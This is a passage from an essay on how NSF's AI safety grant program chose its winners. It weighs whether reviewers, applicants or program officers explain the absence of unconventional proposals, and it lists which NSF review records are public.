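Larks was largely right about who would win, since most of the program's investigators were academics from established fields such as control theory. The fear of vagueness was mostly wrong, because the call demanded more precision than most. The project at UCLA and the University of Illinois comes closest to being vague, but its main task, checking and enforcing safety limits on AI that generates sequences, is specific enough. It looks vaguer in NSF's press summary, where NSF says the project's analysis will reduce AI failures, prevent bias and discrimination, align AI with human values and build public trust, but a press summary is a poor guide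 to a research plan.

It is also unfair to say that the winners just relabeled their work. People who prove that a machine will stay within limits were doing safety research long before 2023, though not the kind that Larks meant. Anyone could test for relabeling with public data by applying Myers's method to the 11 abstracts and the investigators' earlier papers. If the projects were as close to the investigators' past work as their other NSF grants were, the program did not change anyone's research direction.

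The hopes are harder to check. Sethuraman Panchanathan, then NSF's director, said the awards sent "a clear message to the AI research community", the kind of endorsement supporters wanted. It is unknown whether the endorsement made policymakers take the subject more seriously or persuaded anyone to change fields. None of the 11 summaries mentions mechanistic interpretability, although the call left room for it. The program also added little new public money, and part of its funding came from Open Philanthropy, which evidently did not share the view that private funders should spend their money themselves.

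Larks's prediction depended on who would apply and who would review, so it could have come true even if no program officer had considered her own career.

### Comparing winners and losers

Someone would have to follow unconventional proposals through a single competition to tell the explanations apart. Suppose, with invented numbers, that NSF receives 100 proposals, reviewers rate 25 highly, and the officer funds 12, none of them unconventional. The table gives the number of unconventional proposals at each stage in three versions of this competition.

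| What happened | Among 100 applications | Among 25 highly rated | Among 12 funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers rarely proposed such work | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reviewers marked it down | 24 | 1 | 0 |
| The officer passed over it | 24 | 6 | 0 |

The three competitions look identical from outside, but the last one would stand out in the full records. If the officer had picked 12 of the 25 at random, she would have had only about a 1% chance of missing all six unconventional ones. But if only two of the 25 were unconventional, she would miss both about 26% of the time. A program with a dozen awards may therefore be too small to give a clear answer, in which case researchers would need to combine several competitions.

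A conventional call for proposals would produce the same pattern as a shortage of interested researchers. One could distinguish the two explanations by comparing the applications with those for a broader call issued at about the same time, and by reading the drafts of the conventional call.

The officer's written reasons would help with the last step, though officers write them for superiors and are unlikely to admit to fear. Double standards would be more revealing. If an officer declines a highly rated proposal on deception because its evaluation plan is weak, but funds a robot project whose reviewers made the same complaint, her stated reason can't be the whole explanation. If she wrote instead that the robot problem was more urgent, and made the same choice in small grants that nobody would notice, sincere judgment would be more likely.

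| NSF record | Public? |
|---|---|
| Titles, institutions, amounts and abstracts of funded projects | Yes |
| Declined proposals | No |
| Review scores and panel rankings | No, though applicants receive the reviews of their own proposals |
| Officers' written reasons for their recommendations | No |
| Drafts of the solicitation | No |

Agencies can share such records without publishing them, as ARPA-E did with Goldstein and Kearney. NSF let Open Philanthropy read unsigned reviews in its safety program, and it could give researchers similar access under a promise of confidentiality.

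Applicants could also start without NSF by pooling the reviews they received. Applicants with a grievance would probably be the most eager to contribute, so the collection would exaggerate how often NSF declined good proposals. It could still show whether reviewers had praised unconventional safety proposals that NSF declined.
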